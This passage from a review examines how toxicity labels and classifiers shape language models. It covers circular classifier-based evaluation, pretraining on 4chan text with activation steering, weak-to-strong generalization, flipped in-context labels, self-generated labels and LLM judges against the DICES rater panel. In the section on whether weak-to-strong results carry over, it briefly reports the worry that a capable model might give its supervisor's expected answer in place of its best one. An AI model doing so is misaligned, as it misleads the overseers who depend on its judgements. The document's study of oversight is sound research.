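| Actual toxicity | 10.0% | 4.3% |

Toxicity has fallen by 95% according to the classifier's scores, but the actual drop is 57%. The classifier misses the veiled insults that remain, and it counts the loss of 19 harmless replies as an improvement.

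This applies to several of the results above. Korbak and colleagues graded their models with the same Detoxify scores that had determined the markers, so the fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 shows that the model learned to write text that Detoxify scores as less toxic. People may well find the text less toxic too, but probably not by the same factor of 13. Longpre and colleagues filtered and graded with Perspective, so their 52% reduction is also likely too high. Their results on recognising toxicity are more trustworthy in this respect because they used labels from other datasets.

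Grading with a different classifier helps only if it makes different errors. Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier for their draft filter so that they wouldn't be both filtering and grading with Perspective. But they trained it on Civil Comments, which was labelled by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so the two classifiers were likely to make some of the same errors. Human raters are a better check, provided they don't misread text in the same ways as the people who labelled the training data.

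### Keeping the toxic text

If filtering makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, a developer might do better to leave the toxic text in and deal with the model's toxicity after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text on purpose. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training text.

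Their reasoning is that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, and has more concepts than it has room for, so some directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of a concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with informal speech, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it strongly away from informality. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, concepts that appeared more often in the training data became less entangled. Li and colleagues expected toxicity to behave the same way in a real language model, which would allow a developer to suppress it with fewer side effects.

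To find the direction, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each model's activity while it read 8,960 human-labeled texts from ToxiGen. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none, and the most accurate probes improved more. While the model writes, steering shifts the activity of its 30 most useful parts away from toxicity. The table gives average Perspective scores out of 100 for two sets of prompts and the loss on ordinary web text.

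| Pretraining text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Steering made the model trained with 4chan data less toxic than the clean model, although it was more toxic without steering. The fairest comparison is between settings with similar loss, because strong steering damages the 4chan model more. Weak steering of the 4chan model gives lower toxicity on both sets of prompts, and lower loss, than medium steering of the clean model. But medium steering of the 4chan model has nearly the same loss as strong steering of the clean model, and gives lower toxicity only on ToxiGen.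 Since the probes also came from ToxiGen, the steering may be partly tuned to that kind of text.

The 4chan text also helped without steering. After DPO training on general preferences, the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 13.0 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.7 for the clean model. The difference was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, with scores of 25.8 for the 4chan model and 28.0 for the clean one. Automated attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against steered models trained on 4chan text and 46% of the time against steered clean models, but with 200 attacks each, that difference could easily be chance.

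Li and colleagues tested small models, used a single toxic source and measured toxicity with Perspective, which is too narrow a basis for their claim to have definitively answered whether developers should filter toxic text. They found that the benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the text, and recommend that developers find the right amount by experiment. The loss on ordinary web text also can't show whether steering harms AAE, because such text contains very little of it. However, the steering labels didn't come from Perspective, so the result is less circular than those of Korbak and colleagues or Longpre and colleagues.

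This approach makes wrong labels easier to correct. The steering depends on labels for fewer than 9,000 texts. If some texts turn out to be labeled toxic because of their dialect, a developer can pay people who know the dialect to relabel the texts, then compute a new direction without pretraining the model again.

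## Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Researchers call the source of the labels, whether a person or a smaller model, the weak supervisor, and the more capable model that trains on them the strong student. The previous section gave reasons to expect a strong student to repeat its supervisor's errors about toxicity instead, since language models trained on a classifier's scores picked up its mistakes. Which outcome occurs depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many.

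### Why a student can beat its labels

Suppose a classifier can't tell the comments in some large group apart, and each of them is truly toxic with probability p. Annotators call a share a of the toxic comments safe and a share b of the safe ones toxic. A comment from this group then gets a toxic label with probability

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

If 90% of the comments in a group are toxic and the weaker model mislabels 20% of the toxic comments and 20% of the non-toxic ones, it labels 74% of the group toxic. With enough examples, a stronger classifier that can't tell these comments apart learns that 74% of them are labeled toxic. Because this is more than half, it calls every comment in the group toxic and is right about 90% of them, although only 80% of its training labels were right.

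As with randomly flipped preferences, equal error rates below one half pull the score towards 0.5 but never change the verdict.

Unequal error rates can change the classifier's decision. Suppose annotators miss half of the toxic comments and wrongly flag only 2% of the safe ones. If 90% of a group of comments are toxic, each comment in it gets a toxic label with probability 0.452, so the classifier calls the whole group safe and is wrong about 90% of it. A better learner would make the same mistake, because 0.452 is an accurate estimate of how often these comments get a toxic label. This probability never exceeds 0.5, whatever share of the group is toxic, so a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would flag nothing.

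These labels would still do better in an audit than labels with a 20% error rate on both toxic and non-toxic comments, even though they train a less useful classifier. If 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, about 94% of these labels are right, compared with 80% of the others.

Anyone who knows a and b, the error rates in the noise transition matrix described earlier, can correct this by moving the cut-off. A group of comments that is toxic exactly half the time gets toxic labels with probability 0.26, so a cut-off of 0.26 restores the right verdicts. This works only if the error rates are the same for every kind of comment. If annotators wrongly flag 70% of harmless tweets in African American English (AAE), for example, those tweets get toxic labels more often than truly toxic comments do, and no single cut-off can separate the two.

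When the supervisor is a model, its mistakes are consistent, because it always gives the same text the same label. They can still average out if the student groups texts differently from the supervisor. Suppose a small classifier flags "I could kill for a coffee" because of the word "kill". A student that represents the sentence as a remark about coffee will group it with other such remarks, most of which have correct labels. But the student could also learn that "kill" predicts a toxic label, and training favours that rule because it fits the labels better.

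### How much of the gap students close

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment on this question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned that people would be weak supervisors of future models, unable to check work such as a million lines of complicated code. To study this problem in advance, they had small models supervise large ones.

For each language task, they split the data in half. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the reference labels for one half and had it label the other half. Then they fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on reference labels, and called its score the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

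PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The table shows the results of plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels and of the change that helped most.

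| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Preferences between ChatGPT replies | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies |

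Burns and colleagues summarise their language results as recovering about half of the performance gap between a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4. Their best-known figure, a median performance gap recovered (PGR) of nearly 80%, comes from using the confidence loss with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Plain fine-tuning recovered only about 25% in that setting, so the improvement was larger than a comparison with "about half" suggests.

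None of the 22 datasets is about toxicity. The closest are probably four on moral judgement and one on the sentiment of tweets. The preference task is more like the way developers train models to be safe, and its results were the worst. Extra training on the replies raised the PGR on that task by 10 to 20 points. Stopping training at the best point raised it to 30% or 40%, but finding that point required the reference labels.

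PGR also depends on the reference labels being right. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, including 100 harmless ones in AAE that the reference labels wrongly call toxic. The supervisor and the ceiling model learned from labels with the same mistake, so they flag all 100. The student learned enough about the dialect in pretraining to recognize that they are harmless.

| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model |
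|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the 900 other comments | 700 | 800 | 850 |
| Right about the 100 AAE comments | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Agreement with the reference labels | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Actual accuracy | 70% | 90% | 85% |

The student has a PGR of zero, even though it is the most accurate of the three models. For toxicity, a low PGR may therefore mean that the student learned little, or that it learned something the test can't measure.

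### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

Plain fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor, including when the supervisor is wrong. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues adds a reward for standing by its own prediction:

(1 − α) · H(w, s) + α · H(ŝ, s)

H is the cross-entropy loss used earlier for soft labels, w is the supervisor's probability for a label, s is the student's, and ŝ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

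The result is the same as training the student on (1 − α)w + αŝ, a blend of the supervisor's prediction w and the student's own thresholded prediction ŝ. Suppose the supervisor gives a veiled threat a toxicity of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, which is thresholded to 1. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, so the student barely changes its score.

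The confidence loss works if the student is usually right when its predictions differ from the weaker model's labels. If the student learned in pretraining to associate "ain't nobody" with hostility, the loss will strengthen that association too. The loss didn't help on every dataset, and it made results slightly worse for the smaller students.

The method also sets its rounding cut-off so that half of each batch counts as positive. This suits the experiment's balanced datasets, but with 8% toxic comments, it would round many harmless comments up to toxic. Burns and colleagues say that for unbalanced data, the share counted as positive should come from the supervisor's predictions, but supervisors differ widely in how much they flag, as Claude Haiku and the crowd did on Civil Comments.

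### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

The experiment most relevant to toxicity is in an appendix, where Burns and colleagues test whether the kind of mistake matters when the number of mistakes stays the same. For each dataset, they built several sets of labels with the same error rate as a particular weak model. One set was the weak model's own labels. For the others, they flipped just enough of the reference labels to match that error rate. The right-hand column lists possible rough equivalents in toxicity data.

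| Labels that were wrong | Rough equivalent for toxicity |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model got wrong | A small classifier's mistakes |
| A random selection | Slips by tired annotators |
| Those on the longest texts | A mistake tied to one visible feature, such as the word "gay" |
| Those on the shortest texts | The same, for example where short replies need context |
| Those on which the ceiling model was least confident | Mistakes on borderline comments |
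| Those on which the ceiling model was most confidently right | Mistakes on comments that are easy for an informed reader, such as familiar AAE idioms |

The students' results varied widely between sets. Burns and colleagues show them only in charts for each dataset, without overall figures, but describe clear differences in how training went. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout, because they learned the task and could not learn the errors. Students trained on a weak model's errors often improved at first, then got worse as they began to reproduce the mistakes. This decline began much sooner when the errors were on the longest texts.

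Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, a student that learns the task perfectly can be right about every new text. If the errors are all on the longest fifth of the texts, the rule that best fits the labels gives correct answers on short texts and incorrect answers on long ones. A student that learns this rule is right 80% of the time, as often as the labels are.

Burns and colleagues tested the same idea more directly with science questions. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of one language model. The weak supervisors could use only some of the features in that activity, while the student could use all of them, so it could copy any supervisor exactly. The student mostly did copy its supervisors, and its accuracy was very little better than theirs. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with randomly corrupted ones of the same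 accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

A further experiment combined both kinds of error by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own, ending up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the noise was added. Crowdworkers' toxicity labels contain a similar mixture of slips and shared misreadings, so this result is probably the best guide to what a strong student would do with them.

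In the most extreme test, each prompt ended with a sentence giving the weak model's answer, so the strong model could copy its supervisor without understanding the task. The average PGR was 0.2% with plain fine-tuning and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 20% and 80% on the original tasks. A swear word can have the same effect as that sentence if the supervisor flags every comment containing it.

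### When training goes on too long

A neural network can memorise wrong labels if it sees the same examples many times. In these experiments, however, the student models often started to lose accuracy on new texts before they had seen every training example once. They were therefore learning the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels through repetition.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the best point gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) 15 points higher than training to the end. Choosing the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels achieved only about a third of this gain. The confidence loss reduced the harm from training to the end but did not remove it.

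A developer with many cheap toxicity labels could get most of this benefit by adding a small set of careful labels and using it only to decide when to stop training. The careful set would need to include texts whose cheap labels are likely to be wrong. A random sample of a few thousand comments may contain too little AAE to show whether the student has started to flag it as toxic.

Careful labels can also correct the student after training. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels, then used reference labels to train a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. The classifier's average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on models without the fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on reference labels reached 82%. Despite their mistakes, the weak labels had evidently made the right answer easier to find inside the model.

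The larger students copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes, although a larger model has more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's mistakes may be hard for a pretrained model to learn, at least with limited training data. With plain fine-tuning, students of all sizes still copied some mistakes. If, for example, a supervisor is right on 70% of texts and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

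### Limits on what a student can gain

A student's accuracy can differ from its supervisor's by no more than the share of texts on which they disagree. If the supervisor labels 80% of comments correctly and the student disagrees with it on 5%, the student's accuracy is between 75% and 85%. The student can only correct the supervisor's errors by disagreeing with it, but plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels trains the student to reproduce them.

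Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for predicted probabilities. Let D(f, g) be the average KL divergence between the predictions of f and g, so that D is zero when they always match. If F is the correct labelling, w the supervisor and s the student, then

D(F, w) − C√D(w, s) ≤ D(F, s) ≤ D(F, w) + C√D(w, s)

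where C is a constant. The left side limits how good the student can become, and the right side how bad. The bounds don't guarantee that the student will improve at all.

Yao and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result under stronger assumptions. If the student is able to represent the correct answer, its possible solutions form a convex set, and training minimises D(s, w), then

D(F, s) ≤ D(F, w) − D(s, w)

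The student then outperforms the supervisor by at least as much as the two still disagree. The convexity condition holds, for example, if developers adjust only the model's last layer in a suitable way.

This guarantee does not ensure any improvement over the supervisor when the student can also represent the supervisor's labels exactly, because training then removes all disagreement between them and D(s, w) is zero. A language model can very easily represent the rule "comments containing 'gay' are toxic", so the theorem gives little assurance that the student will avoid the errors that matter most in toxicity data.

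The experiments with language models were closer to safety training. Yao and colleagues used preferences about which of two replies is less harmful, with 4,000 pairs for fine-tuning on reference labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. The models came from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Better supervisors generally produced better students. But the students' accuracy fell with more training passes through the data, and GPT-2-XL ended up below the 90.95% accuracy of GPT-2-Base, which had supplied its labels.

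*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) extends the theory to several supervisors. It shows that when students can reproduce only part of each supervisor's error, the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another, even if the supervisors' errors are equally large. A developer choosing between two toxicity classifiers should therefore train a student on each and compare the students, since ranking the classifiers by accuracy could lead to the wrong choice.

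### Whether the results carry over to toxicity

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments may be easier than supervising superhuman models. One is that their large models had no particular experience of predicting what small models would say, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. Such a model might learn to give its human supervisor's answer instead of the best answer it could find.

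This is already a realistic worry for toxicity. Models learn from a great deal of text in which people object to one another's comments, so they can probably predict much of what a crowdworker would flag, including the idioms that crowdworkers misread. A small classifier's errors are also easy to copy, because they often depend on a few words. We should therefore probably expect a lower PGR for toxicity labels than for the 22 language tasks.

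Imitation is a failure only if the correct label differs from what people would say. If the aim is to predict the share of readers who would object to a comment, the student should imitate readers. Imitating an unrepresentative group of annotators would still be a mistake, but the student cannot detect from their labels alone that the group is unrepresentative.

The other caveat is that the student's pretraining text contained human answers to many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, which may have made the right answers easy to bring out. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human writing. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with image models that had never seen labels in pretraining. An old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6% supervised a student that reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. Earlier exposure to human answers therefore does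 not fully explain the student's improvement over its supervisor.

This caveat is less serious for toxicity, since what counts as a threat or an insult is human knowledge that developers want the model to have learned. It does make measurement harder, because Civil Comments and similar collections are public, and a student's pretraining data may include the test comments and their labels. The knowledge is also uneven. A model pretrained on a collection such as C4, which contains very little AAE, learns least about one of the dialects that annotators most often misread.

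### A pilot with toxic text

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, applied weak-to-strong training to toxicity, but for generating text rather than labelling it. They used GPT-1 and GPT-2, which were already old, and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings with Perspective scores. They kept only the openings and continuations that scored below 0.5.

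The weak model trained on these low-scoring texts and then generated continuations. The strong model trained on those continuations, and a ceiling model trained on the original texts. Perspective scored each model's output.

| Model | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.259 |
| Student | 0.222 |
| Ceiling | 0.200 |

The paper reports a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.373, but its formula gives (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259), or about 0.63, which means the student recovered nearly two-thirds of the gap. The printed figure is the share of the gap that remains, (0.222 − 0.200) / (0.259 − 0.200).

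Even so, this is weak evidence that a student can correct toxicity labels. The result is circular because Perspective both selected the training text and graded the output. The comparison also lacks a score for the strong model before fine-tuning. If the strong model already wrote less toxic text than the weak model, it may have kept some of that advantage during training.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether models could tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. They used 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts, some of which ChatGPT had written. A medium version of GPT-2 trained on labels from a small one. In a variation, several weak models trained on different random samples of the data and voted on each label.

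| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 |
| Several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 |

Voting raised the student's score by 0.004 but lowered its PGR, because it improved the supervisor more, by 0.006. The student's score is the better guide for a developer who wants the best classifier, since a worse supervisor can also raise PGR.

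The improvement from voting was tiny (0.004), though Ye and colleagues call it significant, and they give no margin of error. Voting was unlikely to help much because the weak models all had the same design and learned from overlapping samples, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

### Wrong labels in a prompt

A language model can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would follow labels it should recognise as wrong. They gave each model 16 examples per class and asked it to label new texts. In some prompts, every example had the opposite of its true label. The six tasks with flipped labels included hate speech detection, and each had 100 test texts.

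Accuracy stays at its usual level if a model ignores the examples with flipped labels, and falls close to zero if it follows them perfectly. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the wrong labels. Google's largest PaLM model fell to 31%. Small models changed much less, and the GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

This seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The kind of mistake probably explains the difference. Flipping every label is a single rule that a capable model can pick up from a few examples, while a small model's errors on many different texts follow no simple rule. It may also matter whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned, although Burns and colleagues found that weak labels gave worse results than reference labels in prompts too. If this explanation is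 right, larger models are more likely than smaller ones to learn consistent mistakes, such as labelling every casual use of a word as abuse, and less likely to learn scattered ones.

Training a model to follow instructions changes the result. Versions of PaLM with this training did no worse than guessing even when every label was flipped. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and found that none learned the flipped labels, and that exactly 0% of predictions were correct under them.

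A model that resists flipped labels is better protected from bad examples, but it can also be harder to correct. Suppose a platform for adult fiction puts examples in the prompt to show that it allows graphic insults between characters. A model that relies on its existing concept of toxicity may keep flagging such insults, however clear the examples are.

### Leaving out the supervisor

If a strong model already knows the right answers, the weak labels may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models create their own training labels. Their method looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

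U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I

where yᵢ is the label for text xᵢ, I is the number of contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty for contradictions is there because a model can predict the labels very easily if they are all the same. If the model has to compare two replies, for instance, it cannot label each of them better than the other.

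The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a text, assigns the label the model predicts from the other labelled examples, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the new label if the score rises. It occasionally keeps a label that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck early on. Because it can relabel the same text later, the initial random labels have little lasting effect.

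In one of the tests, models chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and the majority choice of four people counted as correct. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 68.0% after training on its own labels, 65.5% after training on labels from one human annotator per pair, and 65.2% after training on GPT-4o's labels. The advantage over human labels is promising but small, at about 23 of the 933 test pairs.

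Wen and colleagues checked whether the model was insensitive to errors. They took correct labels, corrupted them at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's own, and put each set in a prompt. The model's own labels worked better. The appendix experiment found the opposite, with random errors the easiest to overcome. A prompt holds few examples, at most 160 in the harmlessness test, so random errors have less chance to average out. The model's own mistakes also fit its existing interpretation of the task, so they do not confuse it further.

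The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using the human labels that Anthropic used in production. The two assistants had the same average score, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, which may share some of Claude 4 Sonnet's standards for safety.

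The method fails when the model would not find the desired concept on its own. Wen and colleagues set up a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model did no better than chance. Many moderation rules pose the same problem. A model probably has a strong general concept of harm, but it can't discover that one forum bans only threats and slurs while another also bans sarcasm.

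*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. Labels that are coherent under a pretrained model have, in effect, a short description, and preferring short descriptions prevents overfitting. This guarantee is strongest when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the data, so it should be weaker for dialects that are rare in pretraining text. If the model misinterprets an AAE idiom, it may do so in the same way every time, and the resulting labels will be coherent but wrong.

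### When weak labels make a strong model worse

A student can beat its supervisor and still be worse than it was before fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues saw this in chess, where some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. PGR does not measure this decline because it compares the student only with the supervisor and the ceiling.

Training on wrong labels is riskier for models that already do a task well. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data containing some wrong answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, technical performance and safety both dropped sharply from the original model's nearly perfect levels. The paper concludes that less fine-tuning is usually safer than more. The errors were in answers to questions rather than in toxicity labels, and learning to write bad answers may affect a model more broadly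 than learning to classify comments.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained classifiers to decide which text to remove from pretraining data. A student with 224 million parameters improved on its weak supervisor when trained on token labels, but not when trained on document labels. One reason may be that a document supplies hundreds of token labels but only one document label, so errors in token labels have far more opportunity to average out. The filters in the previous section mostly scored whole documents, where the student did not improve.

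A language model could improve after training on a toxicity detector's labels and still be worse than the detector. A full test would therefore score the detector, the language model with only a prompt, the model trained on the detector's labels, and the model trained on careful human labels. People who know the relevant dialects and context would have to label the test examples, because a model that corrected the detector's mistakes would be marked wrong if the test labels repeated them.

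## Language models compared with a panel of human raters

A developer can also skip toxicity labels and ask a general language model whether a text is harmful. The model has still learned something from raters, because companies use human judgements in its safety training, but nobody has trained it on these texts. To test whether it judges better than the people who usually supply labels, researchers need texts that a great many people have rated, because a majority label based on three votes may be no more reliable than the model.

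### Conversations with more than a hundred raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of chatbot conversations for studying disagreement about safety. Crowdworkers had talked to LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, with instructions to provoke unsafe answers. DICES-990 has 990 of these conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the US and India. DICES-350 has 350 conversations, and each of its 123 American raters judged all of them.

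The raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and other policy violations with "yes", "no" or "unsure". If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall verdict was "unsafe". Under this rule, a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions will give an unsafe verdict to about 15% of safe replies, if the errors are independent.

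Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters were 57 women and 47 men. Of the 104, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Almost half belonged to Generation Z, so the panel was younger than the country's population. About 60% of the panel's ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

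An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation in DICES-350, and five others checked the label. The experts and the majority of raters disagreed about 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the experts considered the reply unsafe, and in 4%, only the majority of raters did. This imbalance may be partly because the experts had a lower threshold for calling a reply unsafe. Counting a reply as unsafe when a third of the raters objected would probably remove some of the gap.

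### GPT-4 and 112 raters

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, asked five language models to rate the conversations in DICES-350 from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). They compared these ratings with the share of human raters who had called each reply unsafe. They excluded fewer unusual raters than Aroyo and colleagues, keeping 112 of the 123. The table gives the correlation between the models' ratings and this panel's average for two prompts, one asking only for a rating and the other asking for a short analysis first.

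| | Rating only | Analysis first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The median rater had a correlation of 0.51 with the average rating. Most of the models did better, but they had five possible answers and the raters effectively had two. When Movva and colleagues reduced the models' ratings to safe or unsafe, only three of the ten combinations of model and prompt stayed above 0.51. GPT-4 with the analysis prompt had the highest correlation, at 0.59, which would put it ahead of about 81% of the raters.

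All five models are now old, but the comparison is still a common way to test a model judge. According to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, a formal version called the Alternative Annotator Test checks whether a model agrees with a group of annotators at least as well as a left-out member does.

### What it takes to beat a typical rater

This is a low bar. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of a view that the whole panel shares and a personal deviation, and that the personal deviations are independent of one another. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of ρ, one rater's correlation with the shared view is √ρ. For the average of n raters, it is

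√(nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If the correlation between two raters, ρ, is 0.25, one rater has a correlation of 0.5 with the shared view, while the average of 100 raters has a correlation of 0.985 with it. A model that predicted the shared view perfectly would then have a correlation of 0.985 with the panel's average, almost double the single rater's 0.5, without having any information that the panel as a whole lacked.

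With ρ at 0.25 and 112 raters, the formula's logic predicts a correlation of 0.51 between one rater and the panel average that includes them, 0.72 for the average of three raters, and 0.95 between the averages of two halves of the panel. Movva and colleagues measured exactly these three values on DICES. On the same assumptions, GPT-4's correlation of 0.59 to 0.61 is what the average of slightly fewer than two raters from outside the panel would achieve. GPT-4 matched the panel's average rating more closely than one crowdworker did, but less closely than three, the usual number of votes on a comment.

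Movva and colleagues conclude from the 0.95 that noise in the human ratings did not cause GPT-4's differences from the panel. That is right for random error, but the 0.95 does not rule out misreadings that both halves share.

In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, ten contain a harmless idiom that most raters mistake for a threat. Model A matches the panel's majority label on all 100. Model B matches it on 90 and correctly labels the idiom as harmless in the other ten.

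| Conversations | Share of panel who object | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 harmless | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30 harmful | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 harmless but misread | 70% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Model A's correlation with the panel is 1, and model B's is 0.85. Both are higher than a typical rater's, which is 0.69 if raters vote independently at these rates. Model A ranks above model B on this measure, even though A makes ten mistakes and B makes none.

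The expert labels in DICES allow a rough check on real data. GPT-4 disagreed with the majority of raters on 48 of the 350 conversations (14%), while the experts disagreed with the majority on 34%. GPT-4 was therefore wrong on at least 20% of the conversations (34% minus 14%) by the standard of the experts, who write the rating guidelines. This bound is approximate because the two teams kept slightly different sets of raters.

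### Where GPT-4 and the raters parted

Most of the 48 disagreements seem to arise because GPT-4 and the raters applied different standards. In 27 of them, the majority of raters objected to a reply that GPT-4 rated safe, and 17 of those replies gave advice on medical, legal, financial or personal matters. For example, a user who was cheating on his wife asked what to do, and the chatbot recommended open and honest communication. GPT-4 gave the reply the safest rating, while 77% of the raters called it unsafe. The raters may have been applying a rule about advice that was not in GPT-4's prompt, but their full guidelines are not public.

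GPT-4 judged the other 21 more strictly than the raters did. Fifteen of these replies contained a stereotype or failed to object to one. In one, the chatbot was asked for an adjective to describe Asian women and listed compliments such as "hard-working" and "elegant". Only 26% of the raters objected, but GPT-4 rated the reply moderately unsafe on the grounds that positive stereotypes are still stereotypes. Adding more raters would not settle either kind of case, because someone has to decide whether a chatbot may give advice or offer such compliments.

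Movva and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than others. They divided the raters by race and gender into ten groups and calculated GPT-4's correlation with each group's average ratings. Then they shuffled the demographic labels 5,000 times to see what correlations chance would produce in groups of the same size. All ten actual correlations fell within the range that covered 99% of the shuffled ones.

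The test could detect only very large gaps between groups, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 treated them equally. Each group had about eleven people, and for Latina women chance alone could produce values from 0.44 to 0.64. The data do show that race and gender poorly predict who agrees with GPT-4. The standard deviation of individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across the whole panel and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the groups.

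GPT-4 also failed to predict disagreements between groups. When Movva and colleagues gave it two racial groups and asked which had found a conversation less safe, its answers barely correlated with the real differences. A developer therefore couldn't have substituted it for raters from a hard-to-recruit group.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Pangakis and Wolken warn in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that results on public datasets are probably contaminated, because models may have seen the answers in training. DICES has been public since 2023, so it is less useful for testing newer models than ratings from a new panel.

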